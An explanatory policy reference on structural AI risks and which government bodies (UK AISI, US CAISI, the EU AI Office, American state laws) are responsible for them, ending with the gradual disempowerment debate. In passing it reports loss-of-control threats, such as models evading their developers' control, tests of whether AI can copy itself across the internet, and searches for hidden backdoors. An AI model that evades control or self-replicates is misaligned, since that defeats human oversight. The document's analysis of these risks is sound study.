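# Structural AI risks outside the remit of government AI security institutes: which public bodies are responsible for them

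## What are structural AI risks, and what does it mean for a public body to own one?

Structural AI risks arise from how artificial intelligence (AI) changes incentives, markets and institutions. They can lead to harm even when every system works as its makers intended and every person behaves sensibly. Job loss is the most familiar example. Others are dependence on AI for knowledge, the concentration of economic or political power, and a slow decline in people's ability to oversee decisions made with AI.

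In 2023 governments began setting up technical institutes to test the most advanced AI models, mainly for dangerous capabilities and usefulness to attackers. A structural risk does not come from any single model, so it is much less clear who in government, if anyone, is responsible for it.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for the website Lawfare, proposed dividing AI risks into accident, misuse and structure. Analysts at the time mostly used the first two categories. An accident is harm from a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as making a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic video or recording) to disrupt an election or trick someone into handing over a password. Both categories focus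 on the last link in a causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the machine that failed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways of 1914 to show what this leaves out. European armies mobilised by rail on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and could not mobilise only partially. According to one prominent account of the war's origins, that pressure helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If that account is right, the railways made Europe more dangerous even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

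On this account, a risk is structural if the danger stays roughly the same when one party changes its behaviour. A firm that keeps its call-centre staff out of loyalty, for example, will not save the trade if its competitors automate and undercut it. Deepfakes and car crashes are different, because stopping the forger prevents the deepfake and better engineers make the crash less likely.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the leading AI developer Google DeepMind, later adopted nearly the same criterion. It defines structural risks as harms that could not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developers intended) or one system's safety controls. It adds that the causes build up slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of opportunity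 to counteract them. The paper excludes these risks from its scope because they often require new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply. That seems a fair position for a company, but it leaves governments to deal with the risks.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks". The last category includes effects on labour markets and on human autonomy, and largely overlaps with "structural risks" as the term is used here.

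The categories also overlap. For example, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, in an accident that had structural causes. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its rivals, when the new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Shah and colleagues likewise warn that their risk areas overlap and do not cover everything.

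So the labels are most useful for choosing remedies. Police and access controls can deal with much misuse, and better engineering can deal with many accidents. When the problem comes from incentives that everyone faces, the remedy has to apply to everyone at once, through regulation, legal liability, taxation or competition law. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the biggest obstacle to such measures within a country tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence.

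Researchers disagree about how much of this has already happened. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call on, describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. That judgement applies only to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that national studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, but several other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.

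### The four effects

Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or wages because AI does work that people used to do for pay. Many headlines are based on a broader measure, "exposure", which counts jobs where AI could perform or assist with some of the tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to general-purpose AI. An exposed worker may lose their job, earn more, or experience neither.

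Epistemic dependence is reliance on AI for information and judgement to the point where people or institutions can no longer check it or manage without it. Neither heavy use alone nor emotional attachment to a chatbot qualifies, although *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy of AI risks, groups emotional and material dependence together under "overreliance". Bengio and colleagues describe a closer example, a clinical study in which, after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without the AI.

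Power concentration means that AI gives a few companies, officials or states much more economic or political control than they had. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it among the risks that emerge from collective dynamics and do not require any single AI system to behave badly. It can happen through markets, because if AI brings increasing returns to scale, it favours firms that are already big. It is also the hardest structural risk to classify, because a person can seize power with AI on purpose. Shah and colleagues include the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI in their discussion of misuse. Using AI in a plot to overturn an election is misuse, but the risk is structural if a market drifts towards a single supplier without anyone planning it.

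Gradual loss of human oversight is a slow decline in people's ability to understand, contest and reverse decisions made with AI, even where a person formally approves them. For example, an official in a benefits office might sign off every recommendation from an AI system. At first she reads the files. Some years later she still signs every decision, but she has 300 cases a day, the colleagues who knew how to assess a claim by hand have retired, and an applicant who appeals gets the same system's answer a second time.

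This differs from acute loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators and they cannot stop it. An acute loss has a date and an identifiable system at fault, but the benefits office has neither, and its software may be working perfectly. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between "active" and "passive" loss of control. Their chapter on the subject covers the active kind. A footnote defines the passive kind, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance, and refers readers to the chapter on autonomy, which partly covers it.

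*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of the slow version. It argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated bid for power by machines. The scenario ends in the permanent disempowerment of humanity, a far larger claim than the definition above requires. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That objection applies to the forecast, but the benefits office could lose control of its own decisions even if AI never improved again.

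### Institutes, regulators, statistics offices and ministries

An AI safety or security institute is a government body of technical specialists who study the risks of advanced AI. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the earliest three, in the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. All three were responsible only for the safety of advanced AI, not for AI policy in general, and none had regulatory powers. Their central activity was evaluation. This mostly meant capability testing, which measures what a model can do, usually just before or after its release, to judge whether it could enable serious harm.

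Several of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The international network of institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has ten members, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). One member is the European Union. Araujo and colleagues treat its AI Office as a different sort of body because it regulates the AI market as well as evaluating models.

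Araujo and colleagues see the narrowness of the early institutes as a strength, because a small expert body can keep up with a fast-moving technology, while regulatory powers would bring bureaucracy and political complications. They argue that AI's effects across the rest of the economy are better left to the agencies that already handle each sector. This division of labour is sensible if those agencies have taken responsibility for those effects.

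Those other agencies do different kinds of work. A government research body, such as AISI, investigates and advises, but nobody has to act on its findings. A regulator applies binding rules to companies and can usually withdraw a licence, impose a fine or order a change. A statistics office collects and publishes data. The UK's Office for National Statistics, for example, can report that employment in a trade has fallen, but it has no power over whether firms hire. A ministry, led by a minister, makes policy, proposes laws, spends public money and answers to the legislature.

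A body's legal form does not reliably indicate which of these it does. The UK government's *Public bodies* guidance divides arm's-length bodies into three classes. Executive agencies, such as the Met Office, are legally part of a department. Non-departmental public bodies, such as the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, work at a distance from ministers but within a framework ministers set. Non-ministerial departments, such as the energy regulator Ofgem, have no minister of their own and account to Parliament through sponsoring ministers. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that some non-departmental public bodies deliver services while others only offer advice, so an inspectorate that can prosecute employers may be in the same legal class as a committee that only writes reports.

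### A five-part test of ownership

Since neither title nor legal form settles the matter, some other standard is necessary. The one below is this reference's own tool and has no standing in law. A public body owns a risk if it meets all five conditions:

1. It has a stated duty. A law or published remit makes it responsible for reducing the risk, either by name or as part of a wider harm. A mission to study the risk does not suffice.
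2. It can measure the risk. It collects, or can demand, information that would show whether things are getting worse.
3. It has power to act. It can license, forbid, fine, tax or spend in ways that change the outcome. Publishing advice does not count.
4. It has staff and money for this particular risk.
5. Someone answers for it. A legislature can summon a minister or the head of the body and ask why the harm happened.

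The duty does not have to mention AI. A competition authority's general duty to deal with market power covers market power gained through AI, though the authority may still lack adequate measurement or enough staff.

Aviation safety in the United Kingdom has a clear owner, the Civil Aviation Authority. Its safety duties are set in statute. Airlines and pilots must report safety incidents to it, so it learns of problems even when no crash occurs. It can ground an airline by suspending its operating certificate. Charges on the industry pay for its inspectors, and the Transport Secretary answers to Parliament for aviation policy. None of this guarantees that aircraft will not crash, but if one does, it is clear which body was responsible for regulating safety. A separate body, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, establishes the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but it does not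 regulate and has no power to ground anyone.

For comparison, AISI monitors the release of dangerous AI models, a risk at the very centre of its work, but does not own that risk. It does well on measurement and resources. It tests leading models before release, has more expertise than most governments can call on, and reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It falls short on the other conditions. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it a mission to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI, but states that it is not a regulator and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that three years later the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models and relied on their goodwill.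 Even its testing therefore depends on the companies' consent. Parliament can question a minister about the institute's work, but the company decides whether to release a model.

Monitoring is useful because a regulator or minister can act on the findings, but people can mistake attention to a risk for responsibility for it. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State who signed the foreword to the founding paper, warned there that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology and could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". A minister was therefore aware of two of the four effects when the institute began, but her foreword did not give anyone a duty to address them.

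## What do government AI security institutes cover, and what do they leave out?

The government institutes that test AI models focus mainly on misuse and on models that might escape their operators' control. The British institute also studies some structural effects, though no minister has given it a duty to reduce them. The American centre combines security testing with promoting American AI, and its task list includes none of the four structural effects. The European Union expects developers of the most powerful models to assess four named risks in every case, but lets them decide whether to assess most wider effects.

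### The United Kingdom

AISI's 2023 founding paper gave it a broader remit than its present name suggests. The paper proposed evaluating capabilities that attackers could use, the security of AI systems, loss of control, and societal impacts. The societal impacts included manipulation, biased outputs, and effects on democracy and on trust in institutions.

Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, renamed the institute in February 2025. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee that scrutinises the department, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. He wrote that the institute would "not focus on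 issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was dealing with through other programmes.

In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) presented the change as a clarification, saying the new name matched the team's "essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed on". The change did narrow the remit, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs among the things to evaluate, though Kyle may have fairly described where most of the effort had gone.

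In 2025, Kyle made his department responsible for bias in place of the institute. It would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme supporting technical and social remedies for discrimination, and safe adoption through its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that an AI system is trustworthy). The government broke up that department in 2026. Kyle's letter and statement do not exclude lost jobs, dependence on AI for knowledge or the concentration of power from the institute's work, but they do not assign these subjects to any other body either.

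Both documents cover acute loss of control. Kyle cited a warning in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. He listed the institute's partners as the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre, a laboratory for AI security research and the wider national security community. A body planning to work mainly on employment or market power would have needed different partners.

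The label "security-only" fits these ministerial documents better than it fits AISI's research programme. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written in 2025 after the renaming, sets out six areas of risk. Four are what one would expect of a security institute: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could serve medicine or weapons), criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The other two are Societal Resilience and Human Influence.

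Societal Resilience, which the agenda describes as a new activity for 2025, covers risks that emerge as AI comes into wide use and "interact[s] with economic and societal structures". This is close to the definition of a structural risk. The large-scale risks that the team proposed to model include "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" and "threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market". They also include market instability when many AI agents interact, the mass spread of AI-generated content, and the embedding of AI in critical national infrastructure.

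The Human Influence team studies how AI can persuade, deceive or subtly steer people. It mostly runs laboratory studies with human participants, and also surveys public attitudes. Its research topics include the one-sided emotional bonds that users form with chatbots, and unnoticed manipulation for commercial or political ends. The institute has since published findings on persuasion and emotional reliance. Some of these risks involve misuse, as when a campaign uses a persuasive chatbot, but a person may also come to depend on a chatbot that nobody designed to manipulate them.

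The two newer areas were far less developed than the security work when the institute wrote its agenda. The cyber team had built more than 80 automated evaluations, and the autonomous systems team had a set of 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. The entry for Societal Resilience mostly describes plans. The team would track how organisations use AI, through statistics, interviews, case studies and field observation, and then tell policymakers which risks were likely to emerge. With these social science methods, the team might detect effects that laboratory tests of models cannot reproduce.

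The AI Security Institute's later *Navigating the uncharted* describes the team's task as monitoring how people and organisations use advanced AI in different settings and sending risk assessments to the government. The team's four priorities are critical overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. It chose them partly because it thought it could track and reduce the harm. The labour market is instead in a broader group of subjects that the team was "also interested in monitoring", along with the information ecosystem, education, healthcare and justice.

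Critical overreliance, the institute's priority that looks closest to epistemic dependence, has a narrower meaning. The institute's examples are energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications networks, where dependence on AI could lead to an accident or a widespread failure. A newsroom that can no longer check a claim without AI, or a medical profession whose younger members never learned to diagnose without it, would be just as dependent, but neither is likely to cause an infrastructure failure. The labour-market entry in the research agenda is also narrow, because it concerns threats to economic stability, and displacement could ruin one trade or region without destabilising the economy.

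The AI Security Institute covers more structural risks through its grants. *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, chosen from over 300 applications. The grants fund a project at Queen Mary University of London on what workplaces need to counter systemic risks, studies of how automation affects operators' skills, and risk training for union workers. Projects on AI in local government decisions and AI agents in judicial decision-making bear directly on the gradual loss of human oversight. None of the 20 is mainly about the concentration of economic or political power, although a few study how AI agents come to compete or collude, which could matter to a competition authority.

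Twenty grants of the maximum size would cost £4 million, only about 6% of the institute's annual funding, and according to the announcement, results were expected within 12 months. A seed grant can establish whether a problem is real, but measuring it every year, as a statistics office would, takes a longer commitment.

In June 2026, the institute's website still carried the research agenda, with both teams in it. This is decent evidence that the teams still existed more than a year after the renaming, but it does not show how many people worked in them by the end of 2026. The institute calls the agenda a snapshot of its priorities and warns that the list of risks may change. It chose to study overreliance, and it could stop without any minister having to amend a law or explain the decision to Parliament.

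### The United States

The American centre's mandate comes closer to the security-only label, but it also has a commercial side. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The statement gave the centre six tasks: help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary testing agreements with developers, compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, coordinate testing with other agencies, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

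The centre was to focus its tests of national security threats on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement does not define "demonstrable", but the natural reading is a risk that a tester can show in an experiment, for instance by having a model break into a practice network. "Such as" allows for other risks, but they would still have to threaten national security and come from a capability of an AI system. Job losses caused by thousands of separate decisions to adopt AI would be hard to fit under either condition.

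CAISI has since kept its tasks through another change of name. President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In late November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed the same six tasks, almost word for word, including the focus on demonstrable risks. Most of the documents below use the older name.

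In a March 2026 briefing for its advisers, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. The first was supporting the spread of AI throughout the American economy. The others were promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American systems securely and protecting them from adversaries. So CAISI is interested in AI's economic effects, but mainly as something to encourage. NIST planned to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks and to hold discussions with the White House on what was slowing adoption in healthcare, finance and education. CAISI also had agreements giving it access to companies' own data on how AI is spreading.

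Those data could be valuable for studying labour displacement, because an economist needs to know where firms are using AI before asking what happened to the staff. The briefing gives no sign that anyone at the centre was studying displacement. It also records an instruction from the administration's AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, runs a programme to help organisations judge the positive or negative impacts of the AI they deploy. That work is more closely related to the four effects than anything on the centre's list, though it covers one deployed system at a time.

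The focus on security predates Lutnick. In November 2024, under President Biden, the US AI Safety Institute created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The members NIST listed in March 2026 came from defence, energy, homeland security, signals intelligence and medical research. The list did not include the Department of Labor or the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.

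The testing agreements of 2026 have a similar focus. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release, in classified settings if necessary, and companies often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Testers need this access to find out how far a model could help an attacker, but it reveals very little about what happens when millions of people use the same model at work.

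In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A month later the framework was still secret (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Congress has considered establishing the centre in law. The House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in its draft of 16 June, would have the centre measure risks from AI, "including national security risks and economic security risks". The draft does not define "economic security risks", so it is unclear whether the term covers labour displacement. Where the draft describes the evaluations in detail, its examples are cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The director could assess any AI system he or she considered relevant,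 so a determined director could probably justify some work on jobs, but the draft would not require the next director to continue it.

The draft also denies the centre most of what a body responsible for structural risks would need. The director would have no power to regulate or enforce, and no level of government could regulate an activity using information that a company had supplied about it. The centre could hire no more than 15 technical experts under its special pay rules, and the section would expire five years after enactment. The draft authorises $20 million a year.

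The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the funding "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, but withdrew it while members worked out the right figure. The American Institute of Physics' tracker page for the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists committee approval as the latest step.

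Roll Call describes a broader draft framework by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would write the centre into law, override many state AI laws and include provisions for monitoring AI's effects on the workforce. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 269-page draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would direct the centre to certify the organisations that audit large developers. This would give the centre its first role in enforcement, though the reported emphasis is on cyberattacks and fraud.

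Meanwhile the centre has struggled to do its existing job. Relying on press accounts, Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department in an August letter why the White House had reportedly removed two of the centre's leaders and why the centre could not publish its assessments of models (Khanna, 2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would transfer to the White House. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

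NIST's centre is, however, seeking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra help AI gives people with a task, and it has issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing. Both fit its security mandate. An administration that wanted the centre to study structural effects would have to appoint a director, increase its funding and give it new instructions.

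### The European Union

The European Union's AI Office has a wider legal basis than either institute. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The legal definition includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where a model's advanced capabilities can spread that harm at scale. Read broadly, it could cover many of the risks this report calls structural. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from these developers, evaluate their models and fine them.

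The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, turns this definition into a procedure. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories identify risks by two routes. They must always assess four that the Code specifies:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
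- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale or high-stakes distortion of people's beliefs and behaviour.

Under the second route, a developer lists other risks its model might pose and decides which of them are systemic. The Code gives examples to consider, including risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. No other part of the main mandates mentions concentration of power by name. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether this risk applies to its own model, and it has a conflict of interest in judging whether it is becoming too powerful.

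Two risks on the mandatory list, harmful manipulation and loss of control, overlap with the four effects but don't fully cover them. Harmful manipulation is related to epistemic dependence, but people can come to depend on an assistant that has never misled them. The Code describes loss of control mainly in its acute form. The AI Act's rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used to decide on public benefits, are separate from the Code. Employment is not on the mandatory list, so a developer would have to include it under economic security or society as a whole.

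### Other institutes and the American states

Institutes elsewhere vary more in how they treat fairness and misinformation than in how they treat structural effects. None of the five described here started with a stated duty to deal with job losses or market power. Japan's government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with support from several ministries, and the institute included fairness, privacy and transparency in its guide to safety evaluation. South Korea's institute began with a remit covering technical limitations, misuse and loss of control. Singapore gave the role to a university research centre, which works on testing, safer model design and ways to verify content. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, largely to fund research on the risks of advanced AI. India chose a network of universities and other partners, whose early projects included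 work on bias, deepfake detection and auditing.

American states have done more than the federal government to hold frontier developers, which build the most advanced AI models, legally accountable, but their laws are narrow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

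The words "single incident" exclude almost all structural risks. Suppose that 200,000 people lose their jobs over five years because their employers adopt the same AI system. Their lost wages could easily exceed $1 billion, but no single incident caused the losses, no property was damaged and the model did what the employers bought it to do. The developer would have nothing to report. The "critical safety incidents" that California requires companies to report are also sudden events, such as a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury.

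New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses its duties on mass casualties or damage on the scale of $1 billion. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added independent audits. Auditors check whether developers have followed their safety frameworks, so audits alone would not extend those frameworks to employment or market power.

### The four effects in each mandate

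In the table, "named" means the effect appears in a founding, ministerial or legal text that sets the body's work. "Studied" means it appears in the body's research or grants but in no such text. The European column refers to the AI Office's work under the Code of Practice.

| Effect | UK: AISI | US: CAISI (now CAISSI) | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour displacement | Studied: a secondary monitoring interest, plus small grants on work and skills | Absent: the centre tracks adoption, and NIST plans to measure productivity | Absent by name: economic security is an optional example |
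| Epistemic dependence | Studied: overreliance is a priority, mainly in critical infrastructure | Absent | Absent by name: manipulation is mandatory to assess |
| Power concentration | Absent | Absent | Named: an example that developers consider at their own judgement |
| Gradual loss of human oversight | Studied: a few grants on operators' skills and on public and judicial decisions | Absent | Absent by name: the mandatory category mainly covers acute loss of control |

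## Why can tests of an AI model not detect these effects?

A capability test measures how well a model does a fixed set of tasks. The four structural effects depend on how many people adopt the model, what they stop doing once they have it, and how employers, schools, courts and governments respond. Testers cannot learn any of this by examining the model. For example, a model would get the same score for drafting legal letters whether one law firm used it or all of them did.

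### One score, two outcomes

Suppose a new AI model can do the tasks that fill 30% of workers' time in an occupation. Testers could establish that figure before release. If employers of 5% of the workers then adopt the model and hand over every task it can do, the labour needed for the same output falls by 1.5% (30% of 5%). If employers of 70% of the workers do so, it falls by 21%.

| Hypothetical occupation of 100,000 workers | 5% adoption | 70% adoption |
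|---|---|---|
| Share of work the model can do (the test result) | 30% | 30% |
| Fall in labour needed for the same output | 1.5% | 21% |
| Equivalent in full-time jobs | 1,500 | 21,000 |
| Rise in demand that would keep employment level | about 1.5% | about 27% |

The percentage in the last row is larger than the fall in labour because the growth starts from a smaller base (1 divided by 0.79 is about 1.27). If labour were the only cost and employers passed on the whole saving, prices would fall by 21%. Customers who spent as much as before would then buy 27% more, and employment would hold steady. Spending could hold steady in software, where cheaper work might revive projects that firms had put off. This is much less likely for annual accounts, since a company needs only one set a year.

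In this example, improving the model matters less than increasing its adoption. At 5% adoption, a model that could do 40% of the work would cut the labour needed by 2% instead of 1.5%. The example also leaves out the time staff spend checking the model's output, any new tasks that appear, and employers who cut hours or stop hiring instead of dismissing people. A forecaster would need to know all of these things, none of which is a property of the model.

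Tests miss the other effects for the same reason. A model gets the same score whether its developer supplies a tenth of the country's hospitals or nearly all of them, but the developer has much more power over the health service in the second case. A model that recommends benefit decisions is equally accurate for an official with 20 cases a day and one with 300, though only the first has time to disagree with it. A diagnostic model's accuracy does not depend on whether junior doctors still learn to diagnose without it.

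### Permitted use and slow build-up

Tests for misuse check whether a model does things it should refuse to do or should not be able to do, whereas structural effects come from things it is supposed to do. No safeguard should stop a company from automating its invoices, even if a thousand others have already done so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control would have to happen "downstream", in how society integrates AI and whether people's economic needs are met.

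Institutes also do most of their testing around a model's release, before firms have had time to change budgets, contracts and working habits. A profession may not notice a lost skill until the people who had it retire. Some effects could even begin while testers correctly report that no model can yet do the job. In what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", employers and students who expect AI to take over a kind of work stop paying for training in it, which leaves fewer people able to do the work and makes automation more necessary.

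Testing the same model again five years later would not detect these effects, because the score would be the same. To detect them, someone would have to observe the workplaces.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, extends this reasoning from single occupations to whole societies. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit summarises the paper's core argument that, to the extent civilisation serves human interests, it does so mostly because humans are extremely useful to economies, states and cultures. He expects these systems to serve people less well if human thinking stops being useful to them.

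According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence institutions both explicitly and implicitly. They do so explicitly by voting, buying, striking and boycotting. Their implicit influence comes from the fact that institutions need people to function, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This influence is easy to overlook because institutions have always depended on people. The paper examines this dependence in three systems.

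Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages as consumers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer be households' main source of income, and production would gradually follow the preferences of whoever, or whatever, did the spending.

The state needs citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey the law day to day. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that would be funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar revenue and so has less reason to listen to its citizens.

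Culture is the least familiar of the three. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so beliefs that ruined the community holding them tended to disappear with it. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced and spread much of what people read and watch.

Each change makes the others harder to correct. Suppose companies profit from automation and spend some of the money lobbying against limits on it. The government then supports displaced workers with payments funded by taxes on AI. The payments relieve hardship, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, and they have less leverage if it treats them badly. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic remedy leaves citizens relying on the state to behave well.

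This drift can continue while every AI system does what its operator asked, so an institute could test each system, correctly pass it, and still miss the change. The argument is based on historical analogy and economic reasoning rather than measurement, and the paper leaves the indicators that would confirm or refute it to future work.

### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, makes the most detailed case against the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He accepts that wages could disappear, but argues that people who own capital would still receive the income from AI and could have AI advisers invest it for them. He therefore expects economic power to become highly concentrated among humans rather than be lost by humans altogether. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies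 would lose all their power by competing with one another, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. An owner can also lose control of something while still formally owning it. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the name of the King, who has practically no say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings fought to keep their power, since Charles I went to war with Parliament, lost, and was executed. The objection is fair, and it suggests that people with power to lose tend to notice and fight. The English landowners may be a better precedent, which the original paper takes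 from another writer. Industrial entrepreneurs overtook them although nobody confiscated their land.

This dispute has much less bearing on who in government is responsible than it appears to. If Davidson is right, the likely result is power concentration, which is one of the four effects, and a test of a model would not detect it either.

Davidson's other main objection is that most of the work is not urgent. A slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI, so he would leave most of the work until the problem starts to appear. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which says it is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are, explains why the early stages might not look like a problem. The first firms and politicians to hand decisions to AI would benefit, and their rivals would copy them. Later, a company whose board overruled its AI system might see its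 share price fall. Waiting is reasonable only if somebody is measuring the right things in the meantime, so Davidson's objection supports monitoring.

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control. He saw no reason to expect AI systems in rival countries to collude against people, and thought lasting checks and balances much more likely. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the paper Cowen criticized never relies on collusion. He argues that competition is enough, because anyone who insists on keeping humans in each decision loses to someone who does not. He concedes that no single group of humans was ever in charge, but says that power has always needed human cooperation. Mowshowitz is right about what the paper claims. His forecast that humanity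 would probably not survive such a process for long assumes AI that outperforms people at practically everything, and it is much more speculative.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects on sociological grounds that the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse, while real societies also push back. He cites the Luddites, the Hollywood writers who went on strike for rules on AI, and the European Union's stronger employment protections, which may absorb shocks that other places would not. He expects different countries to take different paths. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that a country which gives up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind those that do not, and that AI surveillance could make protest less effective. Whether resistance would succeed is hard to predict and would depend on unions, elections and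 laws, so a better test of the models would not settle it.

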